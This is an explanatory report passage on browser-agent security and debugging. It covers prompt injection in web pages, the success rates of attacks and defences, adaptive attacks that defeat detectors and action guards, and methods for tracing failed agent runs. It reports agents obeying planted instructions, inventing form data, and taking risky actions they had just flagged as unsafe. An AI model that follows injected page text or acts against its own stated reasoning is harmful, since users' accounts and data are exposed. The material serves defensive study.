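An agent may also do something its user did not ask for because someone else told it to. Suppose a seller on the shop's website adds a note to the kettle's order page telling any AI assistant that reads it to choose store credit for refunds. The customer would ignore the note, but an agent might follow it. Researchers use the term prompt injection for placing text in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows someone else's instructions.

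### Why browsers are exposed

The harness sends the model the user's request and the page together, as one stream of text and images. A language model has no built-in separation between commands and data, unlike an email program, which can display the words "delete everything" without acting on them. Training teaches the model to give the user's words priority, but it still has to infer from the content which words are the user's and which only look like instructions, and it can get this wrong.

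An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because it needs many of them. A return form, for example, may tell it to choose a reason before submitting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BrowseSafe++* that web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, which a detector has to distinguish from hostile ones.

A browser makes the problem worse. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic pointed out that any page, embedded document or advertisement could contain an injection, and that a browser agent can respond by opening URLs, filling in forms or downloading files. The agent often works in the user's logged-in accounts, so text on a public forum could lead it to the user's private email. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is, because the same text can affect every agent that reads it.

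Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading data on another, a rule known as the same-origin policy. An agent that works across several tabs can get around this rule by carrying the data between sites itself. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In four of them, instructions injected into one page could make the agent read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

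Attackers already plant instructions for AI agents on real websites. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found live sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Chen and colleagues examined about 1.09 million suspicious-looking pages that a deployed agent had read over roughly a year. Some of these researchers work for Perplexity, which makes a browser with an AI agent. Three AI models voted on each page and found injections on 58,036 pages. When the researchers replayed a sample of these injections unchanged against seven models, the injections succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks.

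### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browser agents, mainly for its Chrome extension and for Claude Cowork, an application that can also control the browser. These figures come from *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), the November 2025 post, the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), and *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026). A system card is a developer's report on a new model's capabilities and risks, published with the model.

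| Published | Model | Attacks | Success without the safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per test environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Written by professional testers; 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Same 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.08% |
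| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same 129 environments | 3.70% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Written by professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | Same attacks as in the row above | 3.8% | 0% |

The percentages from November 2025 onwards are shares of the attacks the model saw, because an agent may finish a task without opening the page that contains the injection. The 2026 figures are for models that wrote out reasoning before acting, while the November 2025 figures are for models that did not. In the August 2026 test, attacks also succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 with all safeguards on. Anthropic checked these cases by hand and rated them all low in severity.

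The table combines results from different tests. Claude's scores are much worse in May 2026 than in November 2025, but the attacks had changed by then. Anthropic replaces its test with a harder one whenever its models stop failing, so a new model can score worse than an old one without being easier to attack.

The two results for Opus 4.5 show how much depends on the test. Attacks on the same model succeeded 8.0% of the time in November 2025 and 17.6% in August 2026. In the first test, its safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in the second they stopped about one in twenty. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence about attacks that the developer hasn't yet seen, and this may also be true of the zeros for Opus 5.

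Comparing models on the same test is safer, though still not entirely fair. The testers refined their attacks for the 129 environments against Claude Opus 4.7, then reused them on the other models. Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.8 (40.0% compared with 31.5%). In a separate test of general computer use, with a different attacker, Opus 4.7 did far better than Opus 4.8 (0.46% compared with 7.14%). Opus 4.7 may have done worse in the browser partly because the testers had refined their attacks against it.

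A newer model can be easier to fool than its predecessor. With no safeguards in place, attacks in the 129 environments succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and 29.7% of the time against its successor, Mythos 5.

The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 is the share of attempts that succeeded. Without safeguards, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of environments, compared with 3.9% with the safeguards of May 2026. If the attempts had been independent, a 31.5% success rate would have produced at least one success in about 98% of environments. The successes were instead concentrated in certain environments, where the attack worked repeatedly, while it failed every time in others. An attacker who finds one of the vulnerable environments is therefore likely to succeed within a few attempts.

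A result of zero doesn't rule out remaining vulnerabilities. If 2% of comparable situations were still vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 7% of the time. The sample also contains only attacks that testers had developed against an older model. These attacks fail against Opus 5 with its safeguards on, but an attacker who could practise against that combination might do better.

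### Training, screening pages and checking actions

Anthropic uses defences at three points. In the kettle example, each could stop the seller's note from redirecting the refund.

The first is the model's own training, in which Anthropic shows it simulated web pages with injections and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. A well-trained model would read the seller's note and still choose the card. Anthropic also adds each attack that succeeds against a current model to a library that it uses to train later models. The fall from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, both without safeguards, suggests that this training can help a great deal. Anthropic keeps the 129 environments out of training, but the library may contain similar techniques.

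Next, a classifier screens incoming content. Anthropic's version, which it calls probes, is a set of small detectors that read the model's internal activity as it processes a page. If a probe flags the seller's note, the harness warns the model to treat the page with suspicion and, if necessary, to ask the user.

Finally, another classifier compares each action with the user's request before the browser carries it out. The customer asked for a refund to the card, so the classifier should block a click on "Store credit" even if both the model and the probe missed the note. Anthropic calls the combination of probes and action checks "auto mode". With it, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell to 0.08%, or one attempt in 1,290.

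Detectors that screen pages for injections also flag harmless pages. Chen and colleagues measured this on copies of attacked pages with the injection removed. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the general-purpose models but flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless copies. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. A small detector they trained for the task flagged between 1.35% and 7.40%, depending on whether it read the page's code or another text version. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per page, an agent that reads 20 pages has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by warning the model instead of stopping the run, but then the model again has to decide how to respond.

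Models don't reliably act on such suspicions. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages as safe or attacked, and separately to carry out tasks on the same pages. When a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged the page in the classification test 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about a fifth of the pages. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2.05% success rate for the original injections against the same model, because Chen and colleagues had another AI model judge whether Sonnet 5 had followed the injection, while the 2.05% comes from a program that checked whether the attacker's goal had been fully met.

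An attacker who can study a defence may also find a way around it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences of all three types: detectors that screen content, guards that check actions, and cautionary instructions to the model. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise an attack up to ten times. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that saw only screenshots and against those that also received a list of the page's elements. This shows that checking actions isn't a sufficient defence just because it comes last. It doesn't show how Anthropic's auto mode would have fared, because the defences came from published research and were tested on mock websites.

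The safeguards are less effective for general computer use, where probes lowered the success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11% of attempts. When the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, at least one attempt succeeded in seven scenarios without the probes and in eight with them. Anthropic attributes the difference to chance. As VentureBeat pointed out in June 2026, a company that builds its own web agent on Anthropic's programming interface gets the model without the product's safeguards, so the first column of percentages in the table is more relevant to it.

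### OpenAI, Google and outside tests

VentureBeat compared the large developers' disclosures and found browser figures from Anthropic but none from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score of 0.963 (higher is better), down from 0.998 for an earlier model. That test covered only known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. For Gemini 3, Google described stronger resistance to prompt injection without giving a number. A buyer can't tell from these documents which company's browser agent is safest.

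A benchmark by the security company Gray Swan allows a more direct comparison. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government institutes for AI security and several developers. It uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked against several models, in 28 scenarios. The results in the Opus 5 system card give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
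|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic published these figures for its own and competitors' models, but the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others may have had some. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tools, so it doesn't directly measure browser agents. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

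Chen and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by adapting. They took 1,024 tasks with injections found on real websites and let a program revise each injection up to 64 times, using feedback from the agent's failed attempts.

| Model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, goals that require changing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
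| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against the original injections but was about twice as vulnerable once the attacker could adapt, so a test with a fixed list of attacks would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.5 as the safer model.

Researchers have also compromised finished products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company LayerX bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams compromised AI agents in different ways within ten days in July, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. These demonstrations prove that attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

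### Is a low success rate enough?

Developers point to the falling rates. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The technology site The Decoder went further in its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the zero it refers to applies only with auto mode on. Anthropic also argues that its tests are harsher than real conditions, because the test attacker can optimise directly against the scenarios and gets many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's set-up and risks detection with every try.

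Critics reply that an attacker needs only one success. When Anthropic reported the 11.2% rate for its pilot, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without fully reliable protection could be a good idea. In Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

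The risk depends heavily on whether real attackers can practise. Anthropic is right that they can't try a hundred times on one customer without risking discovery. But every paid plan includes Claude in Chrome, so an attacker could subscribe, refine an attack on their own copy and publish it once it works. Anthropic might notice the attempts, but the victims would see only the finished version. The published attack would also work on many agents at once. If a thousand agents read a page whose attack succeeds 0.5% of the time at random, about five will follow it. But if 0.5% is the average over many attacks, and this is one of the few that nearly always work, almost all the agents will.

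Critics want limits that hold even when an attack has fooled the model. For instance, a harness could refuse to send data from one website to another, whatever the model outputs. The benchmark in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tests for such transfers using automatically refined injections. Site permissions, confirmations and separate accounts can also limit the damage without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

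Developers don't claim that their classifiers make such limits unnecessary. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that "the risk is not zero" and strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or handle medical information.

Fixed limits also have gaps. A rule against moving data between websites would not stop the seller's note, because the agent would choose store credit in a form it has permission to fill in on the shop's own site. Restricting an agent to reading wouldn't make its answers trustworthy either. In Chen and colleagues' test, revised injections that only aimed to alter the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks with Sonnet 5, about five times the rate for those that had to make the agent change something. A user who asks a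 read-only agent which kettle to buy could still get the attacker's recommendation.

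## Finding the cause of a failure in the run's record

An operator who finds store credit on the customer's account instead of a card refund knows that the run failed but not why. The agent may have missed a button, the page may not have responded to a click, or the agent may have followed a seller's hidden note. The trace is often enough to tell which of these happened, if the harness saved what the agent saw at each step.

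### A procedure for reading traces

1. Collect failed runs of the same kind of task, with some successful runs for comparison.
2. At each step, compare what the page showed with what the agent wrote about it and did next.
3. Find the first step at which they part.
4. Form a hypothesis about the cause that another run could disprove.
5. Change one thing and run the task again, several times.

Suppose the agent says at the end of a run that the refund will go to the card, but the shop recorded store credit. The error happened earlier, so the developer reads the record from the start. At step 3, the agent clicked "Original payment card" and then wrote that the card was selected, but the next screenshot still shows "Store credit". If the recorded click coordinates lie outside the button, the agent missed it. If they lie inside, the page or the harness probably lost the click, and better instructions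 for the agent won't help much. If the same thing happened in most of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones, the developer has a hypothesis worth testing.

The agent's written reasoning helps to find this point, although it doesn't always reflect the real cause of an action.

The comparison in step 2 is impossible if the harness saved only what the agent wrote and did. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the step responsible for the failure. The runs come from systems in which several agents share a task, often including one that browses the web. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that in at least 21% of these runs, developers could not reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Adding the missing inputs improved accuracy by up to 76.5%, according to *TelemetrySuffBench*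 (2026). Because harnesses trim and convert pages, they should save each page exactly as the model received it, along with a normal screenshot.

### The Invariant Labs study

An early example is Invariant Labs' *What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* (2024). The company, which was building tools for analysing agents, examined SteP, then the strongest agent on the WebArena benchmark. It looked at two of the benchmark's sites, a copy of OpenStreetMap and the administration pages of an online shop.

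Invariant Labs first searched for traces in which the agent had repeated an action at least 15 times. In one, the user wanted to find the bar around Carnegie Music Hall. The agent searched for the hall, got no results, and then typed "bar near Carnegie Music Hall" into the search box about 20 times. By comparing successive pages, the company saw that the typing tool was adding each new query to the old one, and the agent had no way to clear the box. The revised query was sensible, but it never reached the search engine in a usable form. The list of actions alone would suggest that the model was stuck in a loop. Invariant Labs changed the tool to delete the existing text before typing.

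Invariant Labs then looked for traces with at least five repeated actions and the word "combobox", the accessibility tree's name for a drop-down menu. In one of these, the agent had to sort listings for a Canon photo printer and clicked the "Sort By" menu over and over. A problem with the accessibility tree prevented the agent from selecting any option. The company added a command that finds an option by its label in the page's code, which should work unless two menus contain options with the same label.

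A rule against repetition wouldn't have enabled the agent to complete either task, and a better model might not have helped, because the harness didn't provide the necessary action.

The model itself caused other failures. It filled in a contact form with an invented name and email address, and it used a front-page list of current best sellers to answer a question about the best-selling products of January 2023. Invariant Labs added instructions against both habits but considered this only a partial remedy. Invariant Labs also found faults in the benchmark. One task required a product review to contain the exact words "I am a loyal customer", so the grader rejected reviews that said the same thing in other words.

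After the changes, the success rate rose from 30% to 46% on OpenStreetMap and from 24% to 31% on the shop pages. Invariant Labs had also switched to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures don't show how much the repairs contributed. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would have separated the two effects. The traces are better evidence for the repairs than the scores are, because they show that the old tools could not clear a text box or choose from a menu.

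### Models that read traces

Reading traces by hand is slow. Annotating each failed run for *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) took 20 to 24 minutes on average, depending on the type of task. Developers therefore increasingly ask a model to read the trace first.

FutureSearch's *How to Debug AI Agents by Analyzing Their Own Traces with LLMs* describes a review tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tool consists of written instructions with examples of common failures and directions for forming and testing hypotheses. With Claude Opus 4.6, it can review a whole trace in one session. In one trace, an agent had to find the highest closing price between mid-April and November, but it found data only for October and stopped. The tool identified the gap, simulated further steps with altered instructions and suggested a fix. In another trace, it found that the agent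 had failed to run Google searches and so missed news of rising tensions between the United States and Iran. Raising the model's effort setting from low to medium seemed to solve the problem in this case.

Without the examples and directions, Claude Code didn't look up the right answer and missed the October problem. FutureSearch also tells the reviewer where to find the agent's code and the solutions to its test tasks. An earlier version that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 often accepted an agent's claim that it had found the right answer. FutureSearch then split the review into many narrow checks and applied them to every step, but this was expensive and caught only the kinds of failure that someone had already thought of. The company sells AI research agents and describes chosen examples without giving an error rate, so it is unclear how often the newer reviewer misses something.

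*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that scores web runs instead of naming the cause of a failure. A model rates how clear the task was and how well the agent backed out of dead ends, divided up the task, read the pages and checked its own work. A timeline shows each web address as a coloured block with a dot for every action. In one failed run, it shows the agent moving back and forth between a login page and a search page. The agent had used the search page successfully earlier, so the researchers suspected the login page. A developer would still have to read those steps to find out what went wrong.

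The timeline may be more useful than the scores. On 30 runs, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with people's scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.78 for dividing up the task but only 0.39 for backing out of dead ends. Both the model and the people saw the agent's reasoning and actions but not the pages, so they could miss a plausible misreading of a page, even though one of the five scores is meant to measure how well the agent reads.

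### The decisive error

A failed run may contain many mistakes, some of which the agent later corrects. The decisive error is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success. For example, if the agent does not select the card at step 3, that omission is the decisive error, and the submission and false closing message that follow are its consequences.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives a mathematical definition of a closely related idea, the first fatal step. Let ν(t) be 1 if, after the first t actions, some sequence of actions could still complete the task within the remaining steps, and 0 if none could. The first fatal step is then

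t* = the smallest t ≥ 1 for which ν(t) = 0

Every failed run has exactly one such step if the task was solvable at the start, the number of steps is limited, and the same action always has the same effect. In a failed run, ν starts at 1 and ends at 0. It can't rise again after it falls, because any route to success from a later step was also available from earlier steps.

The two definitions can give different answers. The agent forgets the card at step 3, but the fatal step is the click on "Submit return", because the agent can still select the card until then. A developer who wants to know why the agent went wrong needs to study step 3, while one who wants to prevent the damage could add a check before the submission. Loops cause a similar problem. If an agent clicks a dead button 30 times, the run strictly becomes hopeless only when too few steps remain to finish the task. Choosing the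 step at which the agent entered the loop is usually more helpful for repairing the agent.

The decisive error is hard to find because its consequences are often more visible than the error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from Who&When in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent spent the following steps trying to recover, and those attempts also went wrong. A reader who looks for the most obvious problem will identify one of those attempts as the decisive error instead of the click.

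*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) measured this tendency on 550 artificial runs, each with an inserted error. A 2023 version of GPT-4 identified the right step in 68.5% of them. Of its 173 wrong answers, 82 (47.4%) named the step where the failure appeared, although the prompt asked for the earliest cause. Another 45 were off by one step. A simple program that traced each failure back through the connected steps was right 94.9% of the time. But it relied mostly on a step's position, and 60% of the inserted errors were in steps 2 or 3, so it might do worse on real runs whose errors occur elsewhere.

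People sometimes disagree about which error was decisive. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 runs from Who&When for *DoVer* and considered the official label uncertain in 14, sometimes for more than one reason. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents were at fault. In one run, for example, a coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven of the 14, the researchers saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

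Written rules can help people and models agree on which step to blame for a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judging model to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but didn't. If the agent repeats a flawed strategy, the model should choose the step that introduced it. However, only another run can show whether correcting the chosen step would have saved the task.

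### How often models find the decisive error

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to name the decisive step in runs from the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark has two sets of runs, one averaging nine steps and the other 29. The table also includes two specialised methods. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use patterns in a small model's internal activity, while Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, trace which steps introduced an error and which only carried it over from earlier steps.

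| Method | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asked directly | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Rafi and colleagues' method | 46.0% | 29.1% |

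The order of the rows means little because the studies used different parts of the benchmark and some test sets may have been small. The percentages in the first five rows are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs. If those were the sizes, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the longer runs by only one run. No method found the exact step in much more than half of the shorter runs or two fifths of the longer ones.

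Accuracy in finding the faulty step falls sharply as runs get longer. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step uses earlier ones, then traces suspected errors through that map. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, misread it at step 16 and gave the wrong count at step 19. The retrieved table was correct, so the method identified step 16 as the source of the error. With GLM-5.2, the method was right on 52.7% of all Who&When runs, but on only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. Runs on OSWorld 2.0 are often longer still, so a developer shouldn't expect a model to identify the exact step where one of them failed.

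A diagnosis that names the wrong step may still be close enough to be useful. Deng and colleagues' method chose a step within three of the one labeled as the cause in 71.7% of runs. When they gave GLM-5.2 the whole trace, it found the exact step 17.9% of the time but came within three steps 68.5% of the time. Some of these near misses may happen because the model miscounts the steps. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the longer runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' rules. A developer can also number the steps, then read a few on either side of the model's choice.

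Accuracy is much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted the errors. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3% of the benchmark's text runs. Inserting the errors should make the labels more certain, but inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

### AgentRx and its nine categories

Barke and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, try to improve the model's judgement by giving it a list of broken rules along with the trace. Their system, AgentRx, works in four stages:

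1. It converts the logs of different agent systems into a common format.
2. It generates rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any company policy and the steps so far.
3. It checks each rule at the steps where it applies and records violations with the evidence.
4. A model reads the trace and the violations and names the first error from which the agent didn't recover.

Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. In the kettle example, the condition could be "the agent clicks 'Submit return'" and the statement "the selected refund method is the original card". Code can check some rules exactly, such as those that require a number to match, but a model has to judge others. The model that makes the final decision can ignore a violation if the rest of the trace suggests that it didn't matter.

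AgentRx also assigns the failure to one of nine categories, which the researchers developed by annotating failed runs. The percentages below are from 44 runs by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents work together on web and file tasks. The kettle examples are invented.

| Category | Example from the kettle return | Share of web and file runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a tool's output | The agent takes "Store credit" for the customer's card | 34.1% |
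| Guardrail or access restriction | The shop blocks automated visitors | 20.5% |
| Not following instructions or the plan | The agent returns the toaster as well | 18.2% |
| Inventing information | The agent enters a made-up order number | 9.1% |
| Misunderstanding the goal | The agent plans an exchange | 9.1% |
| Unsupported request | The form requires a photo, but the agent can't upload files | 6.8% |
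| System failure | The shop's server doesn't respond | 2.3% |
| Invalid tool command | The agent sends "click" without naming an element | 0% |
| Missing information from the user | The order contains two blue kettles | 0% |

The category suggests who should fix the problem. New instructions might stop the agent from returning the toaster, but they won't let it upload a photo.

On these web and file runs, GPT-5 found the right step 32.6% of the time without the list of violations and 36.4% with AgentRx's best set-up, a gain of less than two runs out of 44. The gain was larger on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, where accuracy rose from 29.9% to 42.7%. Exact rules are probably easier to write from company policies and structured commands than from the contents of an arbitrary web page. One AgentRx configuration cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for asking the model directly.

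A violation that really occurred can also lead the judge to the wrong cause. In one run, the coordinating agent planned its next steps as if it had downloaded a PDF, when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, long after the real error. A developer who accepted that diagnosis would have adjusted the filter without fixing the original error.

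### Changing a step and running the rest again

A developer can test a diagnosis directly by restoring the run to the suspected step, correcting it and letting the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, the diagnosis gains support. If it carries out the correction and still fails, the diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete.

DoVer automates this test. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, asks a model to suggest an error in each, and changes the coordinating agent's plan or its instructions to another agent. It then restores the saved state and runs the rest three times. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the change but make little progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the changed instruction. The table covers three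 sets of tasks that involve browsing or files, all with GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Diagnosis confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On mathematics problems, with a different agent system, 49% of the reruns succeeded.

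The inconclusive tests were also useful. In one, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a linked paper, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time and never reached the bottom. As in the Invariant Labs study, the agent lacked a tool. The researchers added a command for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDFs, and DoVer could then repair three previously inconclusive runs.

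Agents sometimes succeed on a second try even if nothing has changed, so a successful rerun doesn't prove that the correction fixed the failure. If unchanged reruns of a task succeed 30% of the time, at least two out of three will succeed in 22% of cases. A developer should therefore also restart the run from the same step without the correction and compare the results. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods in which a model criticises the final answer and tries to improve it. Neither method repaired any of 26 failed GAIA tasks, which suggests that DoVer's corrections in the middle of a run helped.

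*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step of a failed run instead of starting with a diagnosis. For each step, a model proposes three small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across mathematics, programming, search and medical browsing tasks, including 44.5% of the failed medical browsing runs.

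The browsing result is weaker than it looks, because CausalFlow had a model predict whether each corrected run would have succeeded instead of running the tasks again. After checking 30 of the medical browsing repairs by hand, the researchers lowered the estimated repair rate to 38.4%. CausalFlow also gave the right answer to the model that proposed corrections, with an instruction not to use it directly. A developer investigating a new failure often won't have that answer. Without it, the repair rate fell by 6 percentage points on medical browsing and by 21 on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions where the rate with the answer was only 21.9%.

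Both methods can also find several steps where a correction would make the same run succeed. Selecting the card at step 3 would fix the kettle return, and so would checking the form at step 4. A successful correction therefore shows one way to repair the run, but not necessarily where the failure began.

### Why a live website is hard to replay

To restart a run in the middle, the developer has to restore everything that affects the next step. An ordinary log isn't enough for this, so Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs for their reruns and had to collect new runs with a saved state at every step. Adding this ability to an existing agent system took considerable work.

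Repeating the recorded clicks from the start does not reliably recreate a run, because the website may respond differently. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, restores a saved state before each test and lets the agent act only if stored values and earlier tool outputs match the originals. If a repeated run differs from the recording, for example because a command depends on the network, the benchmark treats any result that depends on the difference as unverified.

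*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves the browser's whole software container, including the browser's memory, so the researchers can start several new runs from the same moment without repeating the earlier actions. They check that the restored page and the task's score match the originals, but warn that later events may still differ if outside services are involved.

Restoring a saved browser doesn't undo anything on the shop's server. If the agent has already submitted the return, the browser will show the form again, but the server will still have the return. Submitting it again may produce an error or a duplicate refund, and neither would help the developer much in diagnosing the original failure. The server may also have ended the login session or changed the page in the meantime.

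When an action has lasting effects, the safest way to test a diagnosis is on a copy of the website whose server the developer can reset together with the browser. If no copy exists, the next best choice is a test account with a new order for each run. The developer then has to start each run from the beginning, and the agent may take a different route and never reach the suspected step, so this takes many more runs.

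## How far the agent's written reasoning can be trusted

What an agent writes while it works may not accurately explain what it did, but developers may rely on it because restarting a run on a live website is so difficult. An agent that writes "The refund should go to the card" before a click may have misread the page, done something other than what it wrote, or clicked for a different reason.

### Truth, consistency and cause

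| Question | Example from the kettle return | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reasoning true of the page? | The agent writes that the form shows the card as selected, but it shows "Store credit" | Compare the sentence with the saved page |
| Does the action follow from the reasoning? | The agent writes that it will click "Original payment card" but clicks "Cancel" | Compare the sentence with the recorded action |
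| Did the reasoning cause the action? | The agent writes that "No longer needed" seems neutral, but it would have picked whatever came first in the menu | Change the reasoning or the page and run the step again |

The rest of the trace is usually enough to determine whether the reasoning is true and whether the action matches it. But the trace shows what the page displayed, so it can't be used to verify a claim about the backend state. And if the agent wrote only "I'll continue", almost any click would match.

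Reasoning can be false even when the action matches it. The agent that looked for a dentist in the wrong town did what it had written, but it was wrong about the zip code.

A trace alone can't show whether the written reasoning caused the action. A model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so a sentence written before a click can influence the click. But the request and the page are part of the same input and can also influence the click directly, and so can patterns learned in training. The closing message can't have influenced any earlier action, because the agent writes it afterwards.

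### How often actions depart from reasoning

Shayegani and colleagues found that some agents on BLIND-ACT wrote down a risk or a safer option and then took the risky action anyway. They call this a thought-action disconnect. One agent recognised the danger of putting private files in a public space and then uploaded them. They distinguish this from cases in which the agent notes a problem but writes that it will proceed because the user asked. In those cases the action matches the reasoning, and the fault is in the reasoning.

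The distinction isn't always clear. In one case, o4-mini recommended a safer file setting and wrote that the insecure command was the next step if the user still wanted it, then applied the insecure setting without waiting for an answer. Shayegani and colleagues found such cases by reading runs and don't report how common they are.

Two studies of phone agents do give counts. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model read an agent's reasoning and the screen at each step and predict which action the reasoning implied. They compared both the predicted action and the agent's real one with a reference answer. The table shows the results for GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, on a set of Chinese phone apps.

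| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning implied the right action | 58.1% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning implied another action | 2.9% | 17.2% |

In more than half of its wrong steps, the model had reasoned its way to the right action but failed to carry it out. This was the largest gap between reasoning and action in the study. Across six models and three data sets, models took the wrong action after correct reasoning in 2.3% to 21.8% of steps, and the right action after wrong reasoning in 2.1% to 10.6%.

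Some of these gaps may be measurement errors, because the predicting model agreed with human annotators on only 77% to 94% of the steps they checked. The matching was also strict. In one example, an agent wrote that it would click the back button in the corner of a news app but used the phone's own back button. This counted as a right action with wrong reasoning, although both buttons probably lead to the same place.

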